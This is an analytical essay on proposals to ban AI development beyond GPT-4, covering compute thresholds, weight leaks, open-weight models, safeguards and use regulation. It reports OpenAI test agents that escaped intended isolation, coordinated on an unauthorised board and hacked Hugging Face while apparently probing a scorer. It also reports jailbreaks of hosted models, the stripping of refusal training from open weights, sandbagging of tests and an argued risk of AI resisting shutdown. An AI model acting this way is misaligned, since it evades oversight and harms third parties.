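# Banning the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4 in one jurisdiction

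## The proposal and the terms it uses

Under the proposed law, one state or country would forbid anyone on its territory to develop a general-purpose AI system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Building models at or below that level would remain legal. The wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training such systems for at least six months. Seven months later, the Campaign for AI Safety's *Submission* (2023) to the parliament of New South Wales turned the request into a proposal for a state law. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would pause training at a similar level of computation.

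### What such a law would govern

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, as when one large language model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry. A program that only looks for cracks in bridges is not general-purpose. The Campaign for AI Safety named crack detection as a use of AI it would welcome in government.

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them. In each step of training, the model takes in some text and predicts the next word or part of a word, and a procedure then changes the weights slightly to improve that prediction. Developers repeat this over a vast body of text. Further training of a finished model, called fine-tuning, changes the weights again.

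Training produces a file of weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model to produce answers, which is called inference. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on servers under its control and sold access to the model.

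Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one such step. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of steps a chip performs each second.) OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives a training compute of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing a page of text with the finished model takes a few times 10^14 FLOP, roughly a billion times less. Proposals of this kind target training largely because of that gap, since a single project has to assemble an enormous amount of computing to train a strong model but needs very little to use one once. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, and a compute-threshold ban prohibits training above it.

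### GPT-4 as a yardstick

GPT-4 is a large language model that takes in text and images and returns text. When OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, it was the most capable model on the market. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need more than 600 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need 23 days. OpenAI has not confirmed the estimate, so a legislature that wanted to set a numerical limit based on GPT-4's training compute would have to start from a figure that only the company can check.

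### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories said laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, and if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, so that any system that followed them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and the tracking of "large pools of computational capability". They denied that they wanted to halt AI development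 in general. They cited human cloning and human germline modification as precedents, technologies that they thought society had already paused.

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or specify a number of FLOP. This hardly mattered for a voluntary appeal to a handful of companies, because each knew whether it intended its next model to beat GPT-4, but a court enforcing a ban could not rely on a company's own account of its intentions.

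InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* reported 1,125 signatures in the first days, and the count had reached 27,565 by 5 May 2023. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. The Australian signatories, most of them from the Australian National University and the University of Melbourne, included the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall and the philosopher Seth Lazar. No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government declared a moratorium, before the six months ended in September 2023.

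### The New South Wales submission

About four weeks after that date, on 19 October 2023, the Campaign for AI Safety, a not-for-profit association established in Australia, filed its proposal with a committee of the New South Wales upper house that was holding an inquiry into artificial intelligence. The association had sent the committee a paper on copyright in July, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), and promised to follow it with something broader.

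The ban is the last of eight recommendations in the October text and takes up four short paragraphs. The other seven are milder and include stronger rights for consumers to seek redress, disclosure duties for suppliers of high-risk systems, and a shift of public money from AI industry support to safety research. The Campaign for AI Safety justified the ban by saying that once overly powerful systems exist, people can copy them and their misuse is hard to prevent, so it is "prudent to prevent their creation in the first instance."

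The evidence of danger elsewhere in the document comes from models that already existed, all of which the ban would have left lawful. In one test, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to hire a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In an exercise at MIT, students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained instructions for engineering four potential pandemic pathogens. The association held that the capabilities of late 2023 were at "an optimal level", with the benefits at their greatest and the risks still manageable, and that many years of benefit remained. So the case for drawing the line at GPT-4 depends on a forecast that the same kinds of harm would become much worse in stronger models. The examples make that forecast more plausible, but they don't show where the risks stop being manageable, and the association conceded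 in its discussion of government use that the level at which a model becomes "overly capable" is not clear.

To enforce the ban, the Campaign for AI Safety wanted the state to monitor data centres' electricity use, reasoning that it would reveal heavy computing. Cloud companies operating in New South Wales would have to report computing activity and follow a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require them to identify who rents large amounts of computing and for what. Offenders would face "tough penalties". A footnote suggests fines set as a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover, and criminal penalties for corporations, their directors and their employees.

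The association expected the effect in New South Wales to be "minimal", because the vast majority of AI development, particularly of sophisticated general-purpose models, took place outside Australia, which lacked the necessary computing and skilled labour. It still thought the measure important as a response to public warnings from scientists and AI developers. That is a weak reason for a criminal law, though the small effect also means the state would have given up very little by passing one. The association regarded federal regulation as probably the most effective approach, and in August 2023 it had asked the federal government to prohibit the use and development of highly advanced AI that is uninterpretable, acts without a human in the loop and shows signs of dangerous capabilities.

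The same document contains a second, much lower limit, which is easy to confuse with the ban but covers only the models the state government itself may use. The Campaign for AI Safety proposed that agencies should not use models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which it gave as the approximate compute of GPT-3. This limit is 200 times lower than the threshold for development, using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The figure seems to be a mistake, because OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3 is about three times higher. On a strict reading, the rule would therefore have excluded GPT-3, the campaign's own benchmark. The campaign's assurance that OpenAI's most-used services fell below the limit looks doubtful for the same reason. The campaign gave no number for the development ban, only the words "more powerful than GPT-4" and a footnote to the open letter.

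In July 2024, the committee recommended, among other things, that the state appoint a chief AI officer and examine where existing law leaves gaps. It did not recommend a ban on development. The national parliament took a similar approach at the end of that year. *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* (Dickinson, 2024) reported that a Senate committee had called for a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, and had included general-purpose models in that category. This approach is use regulation, which governs how companies supply and apply finished systems and leaves their creation lawful.

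### How far the frontier has moved

In October 2023, a model "more powerful than GPT-4" would have been more powerful than any on the market. The best single measure of what the phrase means now is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score per model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index longer than any other model. The models that later led the index scored as follows.

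| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scores about 41 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without that feature have gained 6 points a year. At the faster rate, the gap is about three years of progress. The points are not percentages, so a score of 167 does not mean a model is a third better than GPT-4. The index also measures performance on tests, not danger, so it cannot be used to determine whether the most capable models have passed the point at which the risks stop being manageable.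 It does show that those models are now far above the level the Campaign for AI Safety called optimal. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, half a year after the association filed its text.

### A pause, a standing ban and a ban on superintelligence

People often run together three different demands here, and it is possible to support any one of them while rejecting the others.

A temporary pause stops training for a limited time so that other work can catch up. The open letter is the standard example, although its wording is less clearly temporary than its reputation suggests. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, and they also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Someone who took that condition seriously might never resume training. Still, the signatories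 set a period and listed things to do before it ended.

A standing ban has no end date. The Campaign for AI Safety proposed one, taking the GPT-4 threshold from the letter but leaving out the six-month limit. Its proposal includes no condition under which parliament would lift the ban, though it allowed that the lower threshold, for government use, might move as new safety research appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month pause would keep a jurisdiction's developers about 7 points below where they would otherwise have been. A ban that began in October 2023 and was still in force today would limit them to a level 41 points below the frontier, and the gap would grow every year.

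In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. Like a standing ban, it would be open-ended, but on most readings it would not cover any model now on sale. GPT-4's successors could stay lawful under it, and so could a good deal of further progress. The New South Wales proposal, by contrast, would have made it an offence to develop any of the four later models in the table within the state.

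## Why stop creation instead of regulating use

Most safety law lets people make a dangerous product and then governs how they sell and use it. A company may build a car that can do 200 kilometres an hour, and the speed limit binds the driver. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted New South Wales to treat powerful AI models differently. Written out in full, the case for doing so has four steps:

1. Copies of a finished model cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them.
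2. Once many people hold a model, nobody can reliably stop some of them from misusing it.
3. Some misuse would do harm too grave for anyone to put right afterwards.
4. So training is the last point at which a government has reliable control, and the law should apply there.

The three premises above are not enough to show that training is the last reliable point of control. A government could also act after training has finished and before copies have spread, for instance by making the developer keep the weights on its own servers. The conclusion holds only if such measures tend to fail. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gives a reason to expect failure in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He argues that once a company has built a system at great cost, it comes under enormous pressure to deploy it, and other people are tempted to leak or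 steal it.

### Copying and recall

The weights of a large model are an ordinary computer file, so the time it takes to copy them depends on file size and connection speed. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10^12 bits. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in 8,400 seconds, or two hours and 20 minutes.

Models with about a trillion weights are already free to download. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the French company Mistral AI published the weights of its largest model, which is about that size, on 29 October 2026. A version compressed to four bits per weight takes up about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, and would take 81 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

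People have also leaked weights that developers meant to share with only a limited group. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan (James Vincent, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, The Verge, 2023). Meta asked websites to remove copies, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model, as the company's chief executive confirmed.

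Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, and there is less public evidence of outright theft. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, but these were not model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker could obtain weights. The researchers thought that no developer could yet hold off the most capable state attackers. Their judgement gives some support to Aguirre's worry but doesn't establish how often thefts would succeed.

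Deliberate releases have probably spread more AI capability than leaks and thefts combined. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6 on the index, about 26 points above GPT-4.

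*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar lag in hacking ability. Testers gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The testers also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

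The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and found that public tests understated the lag by almost a factor of two. If the same applies to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. The trend is also unclear. The gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch AI found that the gap in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025.

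These lags mostly measure how long other developers take to train a comparable model rather than copy an existing one. Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5.2 even if OpenAI had kept every copy of its weights secure. This matters for the first premise because rules on storing and releasing weights can stop people from copying a model, but not from training an equivalent. Rules on training can stop that wherever they apply. But neither kind of rule can prevent capabilities between GPT-4's level and that of today's open-weight models, because people already have the files.

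A model file is useless without hardware to run it. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips to run the compressed version of Mistral Large 4. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a chip of this generation at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, so four would cost up to $160,000. Most individuals could not afford that, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could. No computer Apple sells has enough memory for this version. More heavily compressed files, the smallest 233 gigabytes, do fit on Apple's largest desktop machine, but nobody has published a measurement of how much ability they lose.

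Renting is far cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hardware requirement therefore limits how many copies someone can run at once much more than it limits who can run one. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, nearly a thousand times as many as it takes to run it. Aguirre relies on this difference between training and running a model when he proposes to govern AI through its hardware.

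### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Hosted models are different because the developer can switch them off. On 9 June 2026, the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A small group of partners could also use Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

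The order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It lasted less than three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

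A government removed one of the world's most capable models from general use three days after release by sending a letter to one company. This is strong evidence against the view that control ends with training. Nobody could have done the same to Mistral Large 4. A government loses control when the developer no longer holds the only copies, which happens when the weights are released, leaked or stolen.

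The episode also shows how blunt withdrawal is. According to National Law Review, businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products risked interruption even if all their staff were American. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the withdrawal removed only abilities that attackers could have found elsewhere.

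### How well safeguards hold

A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The best of these protections have improved a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts on a version of Claude. Classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Human testers also spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, but that version refused too many harmless requests. In a public challenge in February 2025, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

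Government testers have found the same mix of progress and failure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, however, its experts took about 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

After Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming work. The company still considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant.

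Hosting also lets a developer catch misuse that its safeguards failed to prevent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The company noticed the activity in September 2025 and warned the victims. Because it controlled the weights, it could also end the campaign on its own service by closing the accounts.

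None of this applies to a model whose weights are public. AISI points out that anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model unmonitored. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past those refusals. When AISI and its US counterpart tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, it helped develop attack code without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

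In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which news.at reports as the highest figure among open models. Even if that figure is accurate, a persistent attacker has good odds. If each request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 requests succeeds would be about even (0.966^20 ≈ 0.50). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. A hosted service might close the account of a user who sends 20 malicious requests in a row, but someone running the model on a private machine can keep trying and pay only for electricity.

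Filtering the training data could make open-weight models less dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by removing texts on dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and they resisted further training meant to teach it to them, on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier protections had failed after less than a tenth as much training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and they were much smaller than today's leading models. If the method works at larger scale, a law could require it as a condition of training, which would be less drastic than a ban. It would do little about hacking, which takes nearly the same skills as writing and checking software.

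### How much models help an attacker

Weak safeguards matter only to the extent that the model helps a malicious user do more than they could without it, which researchers call uplift. Uplift looks considerable on written tests. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. In a small trial that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone.

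The results are different for physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the only randomised trial so far in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the procedure for producing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models, as randomly assigned. On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with models completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the group without them, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759).

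The percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial was unlikely to detect any effect on completion unless it was very large. The secondary results, by contrast, favored the group with models, which did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

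The MIT students cited by the Campaign for AI Safety had only obtained instructions. Hong and colleagues found that instructions were not enough to get most novices through the laboratory work, even with the leading models of mid-2025. Those models, such as o3, were already far more capable than GPT-4, so the result weakens the case for setting a ban at GPT-4. The trial leaves open what would happen with the models of late 2026, or with users who have had some training. An advocate of stopping creation could fairly reply that waiting for a trial to show the danger would mean waiting until the dangerous model exists.

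### Harm beyond repair

Much of the law acts after harm is done, through compensation or punishment. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that this fails to deter people who could not pay for all the harm they might do, or who are likely to escape being sued. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would meet both conditions. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19, and no AI company could compensate for a loss of that size. If the model was open-weight, investigators might never find out who had used it.

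Advocates give so much weight to the worst cases because a large enough loss can outweigh a model's benefits even if it is unlikely. Suppose a model would bring society a benefit B, and there is a probability p that somebody will use it to cause an irreversible loss L. If nothing else mattered, preventing the model's creation would be worthwhile when p is greater than B/L. That threshold is 10% if the loss is ten times the benefit, and one in a million if the loss is a million times the benefit.

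With a large enough L, the same calculation would forbid almost anything, so much depends on p, which nobody has measured. Also, p must be the increase in probability over what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) made this point and found that most studies of misuse had not compared open models with existing technology such as web search.

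Some advocates worry less about malicious users than about the model itself. *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, simplythought's personal submission to the Australian government, argued that a machine very good at reaching its goals might acquire resources and resist being switched off, whatever its developers or users intended. If so, rules on use would miss the main danger. This is the clearest case for acting before creation, but it has the least direct evidence because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist.

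### Harm before release

A rule that applies only once a company supplies a model to customers starts too late if the model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, the company whose platform hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

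METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the records and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

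No customer had used the agents, so rules on supply and use would not have covered the test. A ban on creating such capable systems would have prevented the attack. Better isolation would have too, and a law could require that without banning training. The breach shows that a finished model can be dangerous inside the company that made it, even when the company is checking it for dangers. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers, which worked for Fable 5, does not protect against this.

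### Resilience as the alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the strategy of keeping powerful AI out of people's hands. They call this strategy nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Supporters of regulating use argue that a model can't easily recognise misuse. A marketing department and a fraudster might use the same words to request a persuasive email to a company's employees. A model that refused every such request would be useless, but granting them would help criminals. They say it is better to place defences further along, where an email provider can filter messages or a bank can hold a suspicious payment. Such defences work against harm from any model, including a stolen one, and against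 people who use no AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nonproliferation makes society fragile. As training gets cheaper, more people can produce a given level of capability, so enforcement has to become more and more intrusive. If it fails even once, a country that relied on it may have no other protection. The restrictions also create single points of failure, which a safety policy ought to remove, because they leave a few companies supplying everyone and a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in thousands of products.

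This account is persuasive for fraud and most hacking. Defenders can look for flaws with the same models attackers use, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners for this purpose. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A jurisdiction that had stopped at GPT-4 would have no such model of its own.

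Resilience is less convincing where defences take longer to build than capabilities take to spread. Four to seven months is little time for a hospital to replace old software, and biological defences can take longer than that to develop. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was extraordinarily fast. AISI warns against extending its hacking figures to other fields, so dangerous biological ability may not spread on the same schedule. If it did, an open-weight model with that ability could arrive well before the defence.

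Advocates of a ban can also accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor want to build. Better disease surveillance and safer software are worth having with or without a ban, and a pause in capability would give people more time to build them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether restrictions can hold long enough to be worthwhile, and whether governments would use the time.

### Rules that follow applications

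A related objection is that governments should regulate what people do with a model, not whether it can be created. The same system can summarise a novel or help decide who receives a welfare payment, and only the second needs close supervision. Regulators in medicine and finance already know their fields. The Australian Senate committee took this approach when it called for a law on high-risk uses.

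Two replies have some force. Harm that occurs during testing, or that a private holder of the weights causes in secret, has no regulated application to which a rule could attach. And harms from error differ from harms that grow with ability. simplythought observed that most of the government's examples, such as misidentifying people, came from incompetent systems and would fade as AI improved, whereas help with cyberattacks or disease would become more dangerous. (The first half of that seems optimistic, since a more accurate system can still make unfair decisions.)

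It is often hard to tell where a model's development ends and its use begins, because developers keep changing a model after release, through fine-tuning and updates, and other companies build products on top of it. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* examined a draft US bill that relied on this distinction and would have set federal rules for development while leaving deployment to the states. A law that forbids development has the same problem, because a company that fine-tunes a lawful model is also, in a sense, creating a new one.

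### What a ban would give up

The Campaign for AI Safety answered the objection that a ban would sacrifice future benefits by claiming that AI was already at an "optimal level" in October 2023. If that was right, a ban would sacrifice few benefits, because people had barely begun to use the AI they already had. This is partly plausible, since organisations take years to adopt a technology and many had hardly tried GPT-4 by then.

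It is a much weaker argument for a permanent limit. The campaign made the claim while discussing which models the state government should use, and offered no measurement of benefits or risks to support it. Calling a level optimal means that the next improvement would do more harm than good, which the campaign could not have known about models that nobody had built. The question is still unsettled three years later. The leading models are far more useful for programming and for finding security flaws, and much the same abilities make them more useful to attackers.

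simplythought's submission supported strict rules for the most advanced models but warned that even a few months' delay in access to existing AI could hurt Australian developers. Anthropic did not offer its chatbot in the European Union for over a year, and the submission blamed regulation there. Open weights also have benefits that hosted services cannot match. According to AISI, users can keep their data private and rely on a model that its provider cannot alter or discontinue, and some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. A ban on creating strong models would remove these benefits along with the dangers of copying.

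Critics and advocates of a ban both warn about concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would entrench a few large suppliers. A rule that forbids everyone to go beyond GPT-4 carries less of this risk than one that lets approved companies proceed, because it holds back the leaders too, but it still favours whoever already has a model at the limit. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the AI race itself lets a few technology magnates make decisions of enormous consequence without involving most people. Which danger is greater depends partly on whether enforcing a ban would give a government too much power. Aguirre accepts that limits on computing would provoke objections about privacy and surveillance.

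### Which harms the argument covers

The case for banning the creation of more powerful models doesn't cover much of the AI harm that worries the public. The Campaign for AI Safety listed deepfake pornography that schoolchildren used to bully one another, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients through automated decisions. People caused both harms with systems that its proposed ban would have allowed. Regulating use can address such harms directly, by punishing the conduct or giving victims a right to compensation. The same is mostly true of fraud and disinformation, because existing models write convincing text and a better one would add less than it would have in 2022.

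Hacking gives mixed support for stopping creation. Models that find flaws for criminals also find them for defenders, and most damage can be repaired, which favours resilience and a period of closed access. But an attack that disabled hospitals or a power grid for weeks could cause deaths, which can't be compensated. The risk of hacking therefore supports limits on releasing the weights of the strongest models more clearly than limits on training them.

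The case for acting before training is strongest for mass-casualty weapons and for systems that escape their developers' control, because a single failure of either kind could be irreversible. For biological weapons, the case still depends on AI making people more able to build them, an effect that the one laboratory trial did not find in novices, and on the chance that a model's weights would leak or be released. For loss of control, the case depends much less on the weights spreading, because the danger may arise inside the developer's own data centre.

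Even for these harms, the three premises do not set the limit at GPT-4. The submission by simplythought treated GPT-4 as no riskier than ordinary software and suggested that special rules begin at around 10^26 FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Keep the Future Human proposes an initial hard cap of 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times that estimate, with liability and licensing for powerful systems below it. Both accept that some AI should not be built until its makers can show that it is safe.

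## Choosing a legal test for "more powerful than GPT-4"

A legislature that accepts GPT-4 as the limit still has to define what counts as exceeding it. "Powerful" could refer to a model's test scores, the dangerous things it can do, its size, its cost or the computation used to train it. A model can be ahead of GPT-4 on one of these measures and behind on another.

A prohibition also requires more of its legal test than a looser policy does. Someone who faces a criminal penalty needs to know before training starts whether the planned model is illegal. An inspector must be able to check the answer without trusting the developer. The measure also has to be hard to game, or developers will build the same model and report a lower number.

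### Test scores

A law could set the limit at GPT-4's score on a named test, such as the 86.4% OpenAI reported on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But a new model might beat GPT-4 at mathematics and do worse at translation, and the phrase "more powerful" doesn't specify how to weigh the two. An index such as Epoch AI's would combine results from different tests into one score, but then whether someone had committed an offence would depend on a research institute's choice of tests.

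Scores also depend on which test the tester chooses and how they run it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that researchers use several competing tests for the same ability, and that small changes to a question's wording can produce large differences in the answers. The paper also compares in detail the measures a regulator could use.

A ban would give developers a reason to want low scores on the tests named in the law. A company could train a model to answer the test questions badly, then undo this later with a little fine-tuning. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and some worry that a deceptive model might do it without its developer's help.

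A law that compares models directly with GPT-4 would also have to specify which version, because OpenAI released several under that name, with different scores. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and never published the weights, so a court that wanted to rerun the comparison would need the company's cooperation.

### Dangerous abilities

A law could instead prohibit models that can do particular dangerous things, such as guide someone through making a biological weapon. This addresses the reason for a ban more directly. Heim and Koessler rate the link between capability tests and risk as "medium to high", compared with "medium" for training compute.

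Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model may fail a task until someone finds a better prompt or connects it to the right software. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, says in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires rare expertise and involves secret information. Evaluators can reasonably disagree about the same model, which is a problem if their conclusions determine whether it is legal.

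The scope of the permanent ban in the 2026 US bill could depend on a few words. The bill's sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, use training compute to define the models covered by a temporary pause, but define superintelligence, which the bill would ban permanently, by its abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement when they introduced the bill on 23 September, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

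The difference is large because today's leading models already match people on a fairly broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued that the earlier wording covered products on sale. "Most domains" is narrower, but it doesn't specify which domains count or which humans the model has to beat. The other half of the definition covers AI with the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, and nobody can safely test for that ability by having a model attempt it.

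Even a perfect capability test is poorly suited to a ban on creating models, because nobody can run it until the model exists. This is less of a problem if the law governs release, since the developer can test a model and keep it off the market if it exceeds the limit. Under a ban on creation, a test that shows the model exceeds the limit also shows that the developer has already done what the law was supposed to prevent. The test itself can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities.

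### Forecasting from smaller models

Developers do have a way to estimate how good a model will be before they train it. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

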